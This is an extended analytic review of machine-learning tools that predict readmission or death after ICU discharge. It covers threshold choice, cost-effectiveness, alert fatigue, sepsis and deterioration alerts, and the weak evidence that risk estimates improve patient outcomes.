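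Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds by testing every cut-off in steps of 0.01 on 2,000 patients and keeping the one with the highest F1. They argue that the default of 0.5 would produce too many false alarms. Their best-ranking model had an F1 of 0.476, which corresponds to a cut-off at a true risk of about 24%. At that cut-off, one correct flag is worth about three wrong ones, a ratio that comes from the model's accuracy and not from any judgment about patients. The average cut-offs ranged from 0.13 to 0.76 across their models, partly because the training gave readmitted patients extra weight, so a doctor could not read the cut-offs as risks.

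The lower of the two thresholds in the made-up unit has the better Youden index (0.32 against 0.30), but the higher one has the better F1 score (0.24 against 0.21). Neither measure depends on whether a flag leads to a visit or to an extra night.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) judged 32 performance measures by two criteria. A measure should give its best score when the model's probabilities are correct, and it should reflect either purely statistical performance or the consequences of decisions, with errors properly weighted. F1 was the only measure that failed both criteria. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* adds that F scores have no interpretable unit and cannot be used to compare a model with flagging nobody. Both papers recommend net benefit.

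Parsons and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest net monetary benefit, which values health gains in money and subtracts the costs. They compared methods in simulations, using costs and effects from earlier studies. For ICU readmission with a base rate of 2.5% and an AUROC of 0.70, their method performed best or close to it, even when the model was poorly calibrated. However, they also judged the results by monetary benefit, which favored their method. rOpenSci, which supports open research software, published a worked example on pressure injuries in which the threshold based on monetary benefit was lower than the Youden threshold, so more patients would get the preventive treatment.

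*Explainable Machine Learning on AmsterdamUMCdb for ICU Discharge Decision Support* (2021) reports results for the original Amsterdam model behind Pacmed Critical, using a threshold of 6% risk of readmission or death within 7 days. The sensitivity was 72%, the specificity 70% and the positive predictive value 15%, so there were nearly six wrong flags for each correct one. Setting the threshold at 6% implies that up to 16 wrong flags for each correct one are acceptable. That seems reasonable if a flag leads to a ward visit, but for an extra night in the ICU it would be right only if the night prevented a good share of readmissions.

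The same paper estimates that changing discharge practice for certain groups could lower the relative risk by 14%, or about 10 of the 70 patients in the made-up unit. The researchers calculated this from curves of estimated risk over time and did not test it by keeping patients in intensive care longer.

### A cost-effectiveness model built on assumptions

*The Potential Cost-Effectiveness of a Machine Learning Tool* (de Vos, Visser and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to estimate the cost of these trade-offs for Pacmed Critical. The researchers built a Markov model, which divides patients among states, such as being in intensive care or on the ward, and moves a share of them between states at each step. They used seven states and simulated 1,000 hypothetical Dutch ICU patients for one year, with and without the tool. The inputs came from the literature, expert opinion and Amsterdam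 UMC's data.

In the model, the tool improves health but does not save money overall. It costs €18,507 for each quality-adjusted life-year gained, which is a year of life in full health or its equivalent. At a limit of €30,000 per such year, de Vos and colleagues put the chance that the tool is cost-effective at 71%.

This result depends mainly on how much the tool shortens ICU stays, which De Vos and colleagues had to assume because the tool was still in development. Flags that delay discharges lengthen stays, so the average stay can shorten only if low risk estimates persuade doctors to discharge other patients sooner. Misses do the most direct harm when the tool is used this way. If the model used the average cost of an ICU day for the days saved, it also overstated the saving.

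At least three of the seven authors, including the lead author, worked for Pacmed. That is common for an early assessment. Such assessments are partly meant to identify which effects a later trial should measure, and de Vos and colleagues do call for research on length of stay. Kastrup, Holst-Kristensen and Valentin (2024) excluded early assessments from their review, *Landscape and challenges in economic evaluations of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, because such assessments could mislead.

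In *Early Health Technology Assessment of Artificial Intelligence in the Intensive Care Unit*, Zwerwer, Van Der Pol and colleagues (2024) applied a general-purpose model to an AI system that predicts ICU discharge and got a cost per life-year comparable to the published one. If the published study was de Vos's, as seems likely, this is a useful check on the arithmetic but not evidence that the tool shortens stays.

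### When the unit is full

Keeping a patient an extra night uses about one bed-day, and if every bed is taken, it may also make someone in septic shock wait for hours in the emergency department. Under the cost rule, a higher C means a higher threshold. If a full unit doubles C, the cost of an extra night, the threshold p rises from 10% to 20%, and the tool in the made-up unit catches 11 patients instead of 35.

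There is a good moral case for considering waiting patients when setting the threshold. A patient in an ICU bed has no stronger claim to it than one waiting for it, and the one waiting often has more to gain. One surveyed doctor, reasoning this way, would accept a high readmission risk to make room for a liver-transplant patient. A threshold that ignored the queue would protect the patient in the bed to the detriment of someone the doctor can't see.

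A full ICU does not make a patient any safer to discharge, and it may make discharge riskier, since the wards are often crowded on the same days. Raising the threshold when the ICU is full would also hide the shortage of beds. The tool would flag fewer patients on the worst days, so a manager looking at the number of flagged patients sent to the ward would see nothing unusual. In a hospital that is nearly always full, the higher threshold would become the normal one, and there would be less pressure to pay for more beds. The hospital can sometimes free a bed without discharging a patient early, by postponing a planned operation or transferring a patient elsewhere.

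Zhang and colleagues tried to include bed pressure in their risk estimate. The dates in their database are shifted at random, so they could not tell how full a unit was on a given day. They instead used the unit's average length of stay minus the patient's own, and reported that patients whose stays were short for their unit were more likely to return. But their averages show the opposite, since readmitted patients had stayed 18 hours longer than the unit average and the others 2 hours shorter. A short stay can also mean a quick recovery, so this measure is weak evidence of whether crowding makes discharges more dangerous.

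The better policy is probably to leave the threshold alone and let the doctor discharge a flagged patient when someone else needs the bed more. The doctor would record the reason, and the patient would get a ward visit the next day. The hospital could then count how often it discharges high-risk patients for lack of beds. Doctors who overrule flags every day may stop reading them. Even so, doctors should be told about a 12% risk when other patients are waiting, and they can consider the queue when deciding what to do.

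### Who should choose

Someone has to decide how many unnecessary nights in intensive care are worth one prevented readmission, and data alone cannot determine that. A developer who sets the threshold by F1 hides this decision in the code. If each doctor sets their own threshold, the same patient may be kept in intensive care at one hospital and discharged from it at another. The difference between the Amsterdam and Leiden medians would be large enough to cause this.

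Those who pay for the tool have their own interests. ICT&health's *Santeon project AI in the ICU enters new phase* (2024) reports that two Dutch health insurers, Zilveren Kruis and CZ, approved the expansion of Pacmed's software across the Santeon hospital group to make better use of scarce ICU capacity. This is a legitimate aim, shared by patients waiting for a bed. But an insurer or a bed manager sees the effects of blocked beds every day and may never meet a patient who was readmitted, so neither should set the threshold alone.

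The hospital is well placed to make this decision, with both ICU doctors and ward nurses involved, since the wards receive the patients whom the tool misses. Former patients should also take part, because they know what it is like to spend another night in intensive care or to be taken back there. The group should record p for each action and the reasons for choosing it, so that colleagues can challenge the figure when there is better evidence on extra nights or ward visits.

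## Alerts and alert fatigue

After setting a threshold, a hospital must decide who is told about the flagged patients, when, and how often. The tool can store a risk estimate in the record for a doctor to open, or it can interrupt the doctor who is writing the discharge order. Developers often worry that interruptions will wear doctors out. Zhang and colleagues, for example, write that false alarms prompt clinicians to turn alert systems off, though they cite no study for this. Whether the worry is reasonable or exaggerated depends mostly on how many messages the tool sends.

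### Telling fatigue from good judgment

Alert fatigue occurs when staff respond less to alerts because they receive many that are false, repeated or useless. A high rate of dismissed alerts doesn't prove alert fatigue, because staff also dismiss alerts for other reasons.

Alarm fatigue is a related problem at the bedside, where monitors sound whenever a pulse or oxygen reading crosses a limit. *Weakly Supervised Classification of Vital Sign Alerts as Real or Artifact* (Dey, Goswami and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure of up to 1,000 alarms per ICU shift. Many come from a loose sensor or a patient turning over. In the paper's own sample, 28% of the one-minute alert recordings were artifacts, even after brief disturbances had been filtered out. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mostly negative effects of alerting in 30 of 48 studies,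 and in a few of them staff had disabled or avoided the alarms. A nurse can often recognise a false alarm by looking at the patient, but can't tell a false readmission flag from a true one for days.

Overwork can also make doctors respond to fewer alerts. A doctor with too many patients may ignore good and bad alerts alike, and better alerts would not give that doctor more time.

Other dismissals are sound decisions. A doctor may read a flag, see that it rests on a high urea level from long-standing kidney disease, and discharge the patient anyway. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. Some reported less fatigue from poor alerts than from useful ones, although the poor alerts were not protecting their patients. One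 explained that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

### Overload or repetition

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. The first is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they can sort and useful alerts get lost among useless ones. The second is desensitisation, in which clinicians get used to an alert, even a good one, because they see it repeatedly. Hospitals can address overload by removing useless alerts, but to address desensitisation they need to retire old alerts or change how they look.

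One study used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. The typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year, such as notices that a vaccine was due, and almost 1,000 drug warnings. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

The results fit overload better than desensitisation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. To test desensitisation, the researchers tracked acceptance of six new reminders over time. It started high and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because later patients had already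 had the vaccine elsewhere.

Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts about clinical trials in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence for overload is also limited, because their study compared clinicians with one another, and those who get more reminders may differ in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what overload would cause. Some of the link with repeats can be explained without fatigue. A clinician who had rejected a reminder once rejected its repeats 88% of the time, perhaps for the same good reason.

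Findings on override rates are also mixed. A 2006 review cited by Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, but studies with more alerts did not find higher override rates. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a more recent British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who got fewer than 10. That study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and observed them at only one point in time. The 2026 review also needs to be read with care, because it credits Ancker and colleagues with a theory of fast and slow thinking when they tested a different theory.

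### How many alerts a readmission tool sends

If a unit discharges 1,200 patients a year, scores each one once and flags 22%, it gets 264 flags a year, or about five a week. At the hypothetical tool's accuracy, only about 42 of these flags are correct. If eight intensivists share the discharges equally, each sees a flag about once every eleven days. By comparison, the typical clinician in the New York study received around 100 reminders and drug warnings a week.

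The table shows how many alerts the unit would get from a tool that scores patients every hour. These figures are based on an average stay of four days and on the same 22% of patients remaining above the threshold throughout.

| How the tool sends alerts | Alerts per year | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on the day of discharge | 264 | 0.7 |
| Every hour for the last 24 hours | 6,336 | 17 |
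| Every hour for the whole stay | 25,344 | 69 |
| Every hour for the whole stay, with repeats blocked for 6 hours | 4,224 | 12 |
| Every hour for the whole stay, with one alert per patient | 264 | 0.7 |

The last row is optimistic because more than 22% of patients would trigger at least one alert. A patient's estimate goes up and down, and any of the 96 hourly scores could cross the threshold.

Five messages a week are very unlikely on their own to exhaust a unit's doctors, but the doctors may still learn to ignore a tool that is wrong five times out of six. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it proves right. A doctor who did this and could not tell right flags from wrong ones would act on one flag in six, and therefore on only 7 of the 42 right ones. Sending fewer messages would not solve that problem, but a more accurate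 model would help, as would an action easy enough to be worth taking at a 16% risk.

Doctors would probably be slow to learn how often the alerts are right. A flagged patient who returns to the ICU does so days later, often when a different doctor is on duty, so a few memorable cases may shape doctors' opinions of the alerts more than the actual hit rate does.

The alerts that doctors already receive probably matter more than the new ones. If a readmission alert appears in the same kind of window as a hundred others each week, a doctor may close it by habit. The new alert could also draw attention away from the others. Nobody has shown that extra reminders caused the 30% drop in acceptance per reminder, or that the same drop would occur at ICU discharge. If both were true, an alert at 22% of discharges would lower the acceptance of other alerts there by about 8%. A hospital should consider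 this possible harm before adding even a rare alert.

A hospital could look for fatigue by tracking how often doctors act each month on flags that turn out right and on flags that turn out wrong. If doctors dismiss more of the wrong flags but keep acting on the right ones, they are using judgment. If both rates fall together, fatigue is more likely. With 42 right flags a year, though, one unit would need several years to see a trend. Also, when a doctor acts on a right flag and prevents the readmission, the flag looks wrong.

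### The Epic sepsis model

There is little direct evidence on readmission alerts. The closest evidence comes from tools that monitor hospital patients for other emergencies. One of the most widely used predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software for many American hospitals, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

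The sepsis model had a fault that a readmission tool could easily share. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model picked out high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably AUROCs, in which case the last is barely better than guessing. An alert about a patient the doctor is already treating counts as correct in a validation study but is useless on the ward. Similarly, a readmission flag adds little for a patient everyone already knows is frail.

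The commentary adds that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. It attributes the low response to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failings. Staff may also have been right not to respond to some alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that, in two county emergency departments, alerts sent at random would have had a similar specificity and negative predictive value.

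Outside events can also make an alert load more than staff will tolerate. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own patients. It beat the first version in all four systems, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. That is close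 to the 16% in the made-up ICU, but the sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If each score is counted separately, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that measured performance depended heavily on how they scored the predictions. They ran the second version silently, without local tuning, on 31,951 visits to three hospitals in the Boston area. Scored once per visit, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and sent six false alerts for every true one. When they instead scored each hour by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

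The per-visit method overstates the model's performance because it uses information that staff don't have when they receive an alert. For patients who develop sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours beforehand and discards any false alerts earlier in the stay. A hospital that wants to score ICU patients hourly for readmission risk should therefore ask how many alerts staff would receive for each correct one, rather than accept an accuracy figure calculated per patient.

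Most lessons from sepsis alerts do not apply to a tool that scores each patient once at discharge. Sepsis alerts require action within hours and reach staff who are busy with something else, while a readmission estimate informs a decision the doctor is already making. The damage to clinicians' trust could still carry over, however. The emergency department in *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) had already tried an alert with so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. The team chose a threshold for the replacement that was meant to avoid fatigue, and its sensitivity was 76%, short of the 80% target. The replacement therefore missed some patients partly because the earlier alert had fatigued clinicians.

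### Sending alerts to a rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sends its alerts to a rapid response team, whose job is to respond when ward patients deteriorate. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that Epic's software recalculates every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. When a patient's score passes 60, the software messages the team's phones. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the group first adjusted the tool because it was oversensitive, then chose to alert the team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor to save administrative work and avoid delays.

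The software also withholds messages if the patient is already receiving ICU-level or comfort care, or if a rapid response or sepsis alert has gone out in the past six hours, according to Pennic (2026) in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*.

In *NEJM AI* in 2026, Thomas Nahass and colleagues compared high-risk patients treated before and after the system's introduction, 23,132 in all, at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and that the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for risk. The team attended 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

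Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, rightly describes this as an association. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove the benefit, because other things change over the same period, so Pennic overstates the result in writing that the study proved it. The hospitals also trained their staff, and the researchers credit the whole programme rather than the messages alone. The mix of patients in the group could have changed too. If nurses recorded their assessments more fully after the training, more moderately ill patients might have scored above 60, and the group's death rate would have fallen even if no lives were saved. Adjusting for risk may not fully correct this.

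Comparing patients whose alerts reach staff with patients whose alerts are generated but not sent comes closer to isolating the effect of the alert itself. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a non-randomised study of 2,740 patients that made this comparison. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above a threshold with similar patients just below it. According to a University of Nebraska Medical Center summary of that paper, emergencies were 10.4 percentage points less common with the alert-based programme. But the study counted a call to the rapid response team as an emergency to avoid, whereas in New Jersey lives were saved by making more of these calls.

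Stronger evidence comes from a trial with about 60,000 admissions, which randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use an early warning system or not. The system used the notes and measurements that nurses record. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the system, compared with 0.95% in the others. The result suggests that frequently updated warnings can help patients when staff have a clear way to respond.

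For ICU readmission, the most useful lesson is who should receive the alerts. A hospital could send a message about each flagged patient to an outreach nurse, who would get about five a week and would expect them. The size of the benefit is much less likely to carry over. Before the system was introduced in New Jersey, nearly a quarter of the high-risk patients died, and a team arriving at the bedside would often find someone visibly ill. A patient who has just left intensive care with a 16% risk usually looks well, so the nurse may find nothing to treat that day.

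### Blocking repeated alerts

Any tool that scores patients repeatedly needs a rule for when to send another alert about the same patient. The simplest rule is a timer. DIHI, a health innovation institute at Duke University, describes a tool that predicts patient deterioration and updates its predictions every 20 minutes. After it pages staff about a high-risk patient, it sends nothing more about that patient for six hours.

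Blocking further alerts for a set time after each one reduces their number but does not make them more accurate. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour block greatly reduced the number of sepsis alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. A block can also suppress important alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour block, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, partly because early false alerts blocked later ones for patients who were about to develop sepsis. This result may overstate the harm, since a nurse who had received the first alert might still be watching the patient.

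Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, studied repeated alerts in intensive care by replaying the records of 100 ICU stays hour by hour through several monitoring systems. One system, a general-purpose language model with clinical tools but no maintained record of the patient's course, produced 1,177 alerts about single abnormal values, of which 498 (42%) were duplicates. The researchers' own system, ICUGuardian, used the same language model but kept track of earlier alerts and sent a new one only if a problem worsened or came back. It produced 234 alerts with no duplicates and detected 98% of the events, compared with 78% for the simpler system.

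In the same study, blocking alerts with a timer worked less well than ICUGuardian. A fixed rule for detecting deterioration across several organs caught 85% of events but sent 45 alerts per event caught. Adding a 12-hour block cut this to 6 alerts, but the rule then caught only 70% of events. ICUGuardian caught 71% with 2.6 alerts per event caught. However, its blocking caused one of the 13 cases in which it failed to anticipate a treatment.

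These figures show that much of an alert load can be repetition, which a hospital can remove without missing more patients. The replay did not test whether clinicians would respond better to fewer alerts, since none had to act on the alerts. The researchers had also chosen stays with many events.

### Matching the message to the decision

A risk estimate shown only on request, as with Pacmed Critical, does not interrupt anyone and so causes little or no alert fatigue. However, it can only help if the doctor opens it, and a doctor who is sure that a patient can leave the ICU has the least reason to do so, even though the doctor may be wrong.

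Putting the estimate on the discharge checklist avoids this problem. The doctor sees it for all 1,200 patients when deciding on discharge, with no separate window to close. This also avoids the bad timing that hospital staff complained about in interviews. Doctors may start ticking the item without reading it, though, so it should require a specific entry, such as who will visit a high-risk patient on the ward.

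An interrupting alert is the hardest kind to overlook and adds the most to the existing alert load. It could appear when the doctor signs the discharge order, but by then the ward has often prepared a bed and the family may be on its way. It would be easier to justify for the few patients at very high risk, or when a patient's condition worsens after the doctor has checked the risk estimate.

Hospitals can send messages to an outreach team, which arranges care after discharge and does not change the discharge decision. They can also set the team's workload in advance. HIT Consultant describes a team of intensive care doctors at Mount Sinai who review the 15 patients with the highest predicted risk every day. The team does not review patients ranked below the top 15, even if their predicted risk is also high.

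A tool that predicts readmission or death within 7 days would probably work best with an estimate on the checklist and a message to the outreach team about each flagged patient who leaves the unit. The unit could then do without interruptive alerts, at least until it knows how often doctors act on the estimates they already see. If the unit updates the estimates during the stay, it should send a second message only when a patient's condition has changed enough to call for a different action.

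## Whether risk estimates change decisions and outcomes

A risk estimate on a discharge checklist helps a patient only if it gives the doctor new information, the doctor changes the patient's care because of it, and the change works. Researchers know a fair amount about how well doctors and models predict readmission. They know much less about whether estimates change decisions, and very little about whether patients do better as a result.

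### What clinicians already know

*Accuracy of Clinicians' Ability to Predict the Need for Intensive Care Unit* (2020) reports 2,833 ratings of 938 transfers from a Chicago medical ICU to the ward between October 2015 and September 2017. Before each transfer, after the daily round, nurses and doctors rated from 1 to 10 how likely the patient was to return to intensive care within 48 hours. Forty patients (4%) returned within that time. The median rating had an AUROC of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.78). The only clear difference between groups was between nurses (0.73) and interns, the most junior doctors (0.60).

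The conference abstract *Man vs. machine* (2019) compares these ratings with a machine-learning model on 937 of the discharges, this time for predicting any return to intensive care during the same hospital stay. Of these patients, 114 returned. The AUROC was 0.71 for the clinicians, 0.78 for the model and 0.79 for the two combined. If scores follow the two bell curves used earlier and each method wrongly flags a fifth of the patients who do not return, the clinicians would catch 54 of the 114 who do, the model 68 and the combination 70.

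So adding the model to the clinicians' ratings improves prediction a good deal, but the ratings add almost nothing to the model. This suggests that the ratings mostly reflected information already in the record. Independent knowledge would have improved the model's predictions more. For example, if nurses worried about one patient in ten, and those patients returned four times as often as others with the same estimated risk, adding that worry to a model with an AUROC of 0.72 would raise the AUROC to about 0.76.

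A nurse's concern may still be useful once a model is running. The researchers used the median rating, which discards a lone dissent. If a nurse gives a patient 9 and two doctors give 3, the median is 3. The clinicians had also already kept the patients who worried them most in the ICU, so the ratings cover only patients whom someone thought fit to leave. Some clinicians may have arranged closer monitoring on the ward for patients they were worried about, and if that prevented a return, the worry counted as an error. The model also had a small timing advantage because it used data from the moment of discharge, while a rating could be up to 36 hours old.

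### Doctors and a model judging readiness

*Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* compares doctors and a model on whether a patient is ready to leave the ICU that day. Across 1,986 patient-days in the Cleveland Clinic's medical ICUs in April and May 2020, the model's prediction matched the doctors' decision at the 8:30 morning review 84.5% of the time.

Predicting that no patient was ever ready for discharge would have matched the doctors' decisions on 89.5% of the days, more often than the model did, because doctors discharged a patient on only 209 of them. The model classified the patient as ready on 89 of those 209 days. Patients discharged against the model's prediction had roughly twice the risk of readmission or death within 72 hours as those it classified as ready. The paper reports this ratio as 2.32 in one place, 2.23 in another and seven in its discussion. Even the lower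 figures are imprecise, because there were only 30 such events in the whole 2020 group.

The researchers then read the charts behind the 307 disagreements. In 63% the patient was medically ready, and most of these patients left later the same day, so the disagreement was often over a few hours. In another 20% the patient had a reason to stay that the model had missed, such as a planned endoscopy or new confusion. In 9% the doctors were being cautious, for example with a patient who had come off a ventilator less than a day before. In the remaining 8%, data errors led the model to rate patients as ready while they were on dialysis, high-flow oxygen or drugs to support blood pressure, which a doctor at the bedside would notice at once.

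None of these comparisons put an estimate in front of a doctor who was making the decision.

### SWIFT on the daily round

Gajic, Malinchoc and Comfere, who introduced the five-input SWIFT points score in 2008, wrote that nobody knew whether using it for discharge decisions would reduce readmissions. In a study published in 2014, the medical ICU at an academic medical centre added each patient's SWIFT score and percentage risk to its daily rounds. The researchers compared 1,906 patients discharged before the change with 1,938 discharged after it.

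After the change, 26.2% of patients scored above 15, the cut-off for high risk. Staff discussed the score for only 25% of these patients when planning the discharge. Across all patients, doctors changed their decision in 108 cases, 30% of those where staff discussed the score. That implies about 360 discussions, of which only about 127 concerned high-risk patients. When the score was above the cut-off, doctors tended to keep the patient longer or choose a unit with monitoring.

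Readmissions did not fall after the change. The readmission rate went from 1.9% to 2.4% within 24 hours and from 6.5% to 7.4% within 7 days. Chance could explain both increases, and adjusting for severity of illness made no difference.

Low use is the obvious explanation, since three-quarters of the high-risk patients left without anyone mentioning the score. But SWIFT is a weak score, the responses may not have worked, and a before-and-after comparison of this size can miss a real benefit. The rough calculation in the table helps to separate these explanations. About 143 patients returned within 7 days after the change. At an AUROC of 0.69, SWIFT's best result in later tests, a cut-off that flags 26% of all patients would catch about half of those who returned. The table assumes that staff discuss and change decisions at the study's rates, and that a changed decision prevents one return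 in ten. Each row includes the improvements from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Returning patients flagged | Discussed | Decision changed | Returns prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 72 | 18 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Staff discuss every flagged patient | 72 | 72 | 22 | 2 |
| Doctors change every decision they discuss | 72 | 72 | 72 | 7 |
| The score catches 80% of returning patients | 114 | 114 | 114 | 11 |
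| The action prevents half of the returns | 114 | 114 | 114 | 57 |

The margin of error on the 7-day comparison is about 1.6 percentage points, or 31 patients, and only the last row exceeds it. Low use alone was therefore enough to prevent a detectable benefit. Even if staff had made full use of a much better score, the result would still have been in doubt unless their response worked far better than any shown so far. The study is good evidence that adding a score to the round does not get staff to use it, but very weak evidence about the effect of using it.

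Van der Meijden argues in a thesis proposition that even a flawless model has no value unless the hospital builds it into the clinical workflow. The New Jersey alerts went straight to a team whose job was to respond to them, whereas someone had to remember to bring up SWIFT during a busy round.

### The Pacmed Critical study

Amsterdam UMC and Leiden University Medical Center registered a study of Pacmed Critical on ClinicalTrials.gov in 2022 (NCT05497505). The study compares periods when doctors have the software with periods when they do not, with a planned enrollment of 1,500 patients. When the software is available, the team first decides who is eligible for discharge and then consults its estimate. The study excludes patients in palliative care, patients who are not to return to intensive care, and patients with COVID-19.

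The study's main outcomes are the accuracy and calibration of the model's estimates of the risk of readmission or death within 7 days, compared with the intensivists' own estimates. Secondary outcomes are readmissions, deaths, length of stay and the number of discharge decisions changed. This ordering is sensible because the study is too small to show an effect on patients. With 750 patients in each group and an outcome rate of 6%, the margin of error for the difference between groups is about 2.4 percentage points, so even a fall from 6% to 4% could be due to chance.

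The first patient joined the study in March 2022, and the researchers expected to finish in June 2023. The registry entry dates from August 2022, the same month the Amsterdam doctors told NL Times that they would investigate how the software worked in practice. No results seem to have appeared since. ICT&health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026) describes the software's spread to other hospitals but gives no figures on readmissions or deaths.

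*Positief beoordeelde snelle toets Santeon Pacmed datagedreven technologie IC zorg* (2023), from the Dutch insurers' association Zorgverzekeraars Nederland, nonetheless lists fewer readmissions, fewer complications and shorter stays among the project's aims. A tool that ranks patients well by risk could reduce both readmissions and length of stay. Suppose a unit keeps 100 patients with a 20% risk of readmission for an extra night and discharges 100 patients with a 2% risk a night sooner. If the extra night lowers risk by a tenth in relative terms and the earlier discharge raises it by a tenth, the unit prevents two readmissions, causes 0.2 and uses no extra bed-days. Nobody has measured whether a night in intensive care has that effect.

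Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network*, report a similar result at seven hospitals in Connecticut. Their tool covers all inpatients and predicts, among other things, who will go home within 48 hours. When they combined its predictions with doctors' own, they could identify at least 10% more discharges, and the patients selected had fewer hospital readmissions within 7 and 30 days. After the hospitals began using the tool, the average stay fell by 0.67 days. A later version gives 0.63 days and attributes the fall to doctors starting discharge paperwork earlier.

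Encouragingly, the tool seems to have changed what staff did. However, the benefit measured after adoption is a shorter stay, and sending a patient home from an ordinary ward is a different decision from moving one out of intensive care. The hospitals introduced the tool gradually and without randomisation, and several researchers work for the hospital network or a company involved in the project.

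No randomised trial of a readmission tool at ICU discharge seems to have reported patient outcomes. One likely reason is that such a trial would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in readmission or death from 6% to 5.4%, it would need about 47,000 patients, a year's discharges from 36 hospitals the size of OLVG. ISRCTN's *PROgnosiS Prediction after Enhanced or CriTical care* registers a British cohort study to develop and test a model that predicts readmission, cardiac arrest or death after intensive care. The study will measure how well the model predicts, but not whether using it helps patients. The Health Research Authority's *SMARTT Critical Care Pathways V1* describes a Bristol-led project on a tool for ICU transfers, which starts from the estimate that around a quarter of patients stay too long or not long enough. If that is right, doctors could time many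 transfers better, moving some patients out earlier and keeping others longer.

### High risk and likely benefit

Even a perfect risk estimate doesn't show which patients extra care would help. For example, a man with end-stage heart failure might have a 40% risk of returning to the ICU within 7 days, and a woman with a weak cough a 12% risk. If daily nurse visits would lower his risk to 38% and regular suctioning would lower hers to 6%, a nurse with time for only one of them should see the woman, but a list sorted by risk puts the man first.

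In a November 2026 study of 30-day returns to a Taiwanese hospital, Po and colleagues reported a return rate of 81.1% in the highest risk tier. Many of those returns were probably planned, so intensive follow-up might not prevent them. Po and colleagues warn against treating the high rate as evidence that more care would reduce it.

The hospital already offered three services, none of which used the model to choose patients. The most promising figures come from 43 patients who had remote monitoring at home. In the three months after enrolment they averaged 3.5 days in hospital, down from 9.5 in the three months before, and readmissions per patient fell from 0.58 to 0.28. But people tend to join such a programme after a bad spell and usually do better in the following months anyway, so without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how much the monitoring contributed. At 12 months the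 differences in hospital days and emergency visits were no longer statistically clear.

To rank patients by benefit, researchers need to know what happens to similar patients with and without the extra care. Ordinary records are poor evidence of this because doctors give more care to patients who look sicker, which can make the care appear harmful. Remoundou and colleagues tried to correct for this, but their method yields only hypotheses. Randomising the care is more reliable. A hospital that can visit only half of its flagged patients could use a lottery to choose whom to visit, which would be fair to the patients and would show whether the visits work and for whom.

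### What staff can do for a flagged patient

The simplest response is to keep the patient in intensive care for another night. None of the studies discussed so far randomised patients to an extra night, and the option is often unavailable. Barriga-Gallegos and colleagues note that critical care units in many countries routinely run at close to 90% occupancy, and that a bed is usable only if there are staff for it. Random assignment could be ethical here too, when the unit has room and the doctors are truly undecided about the patient.

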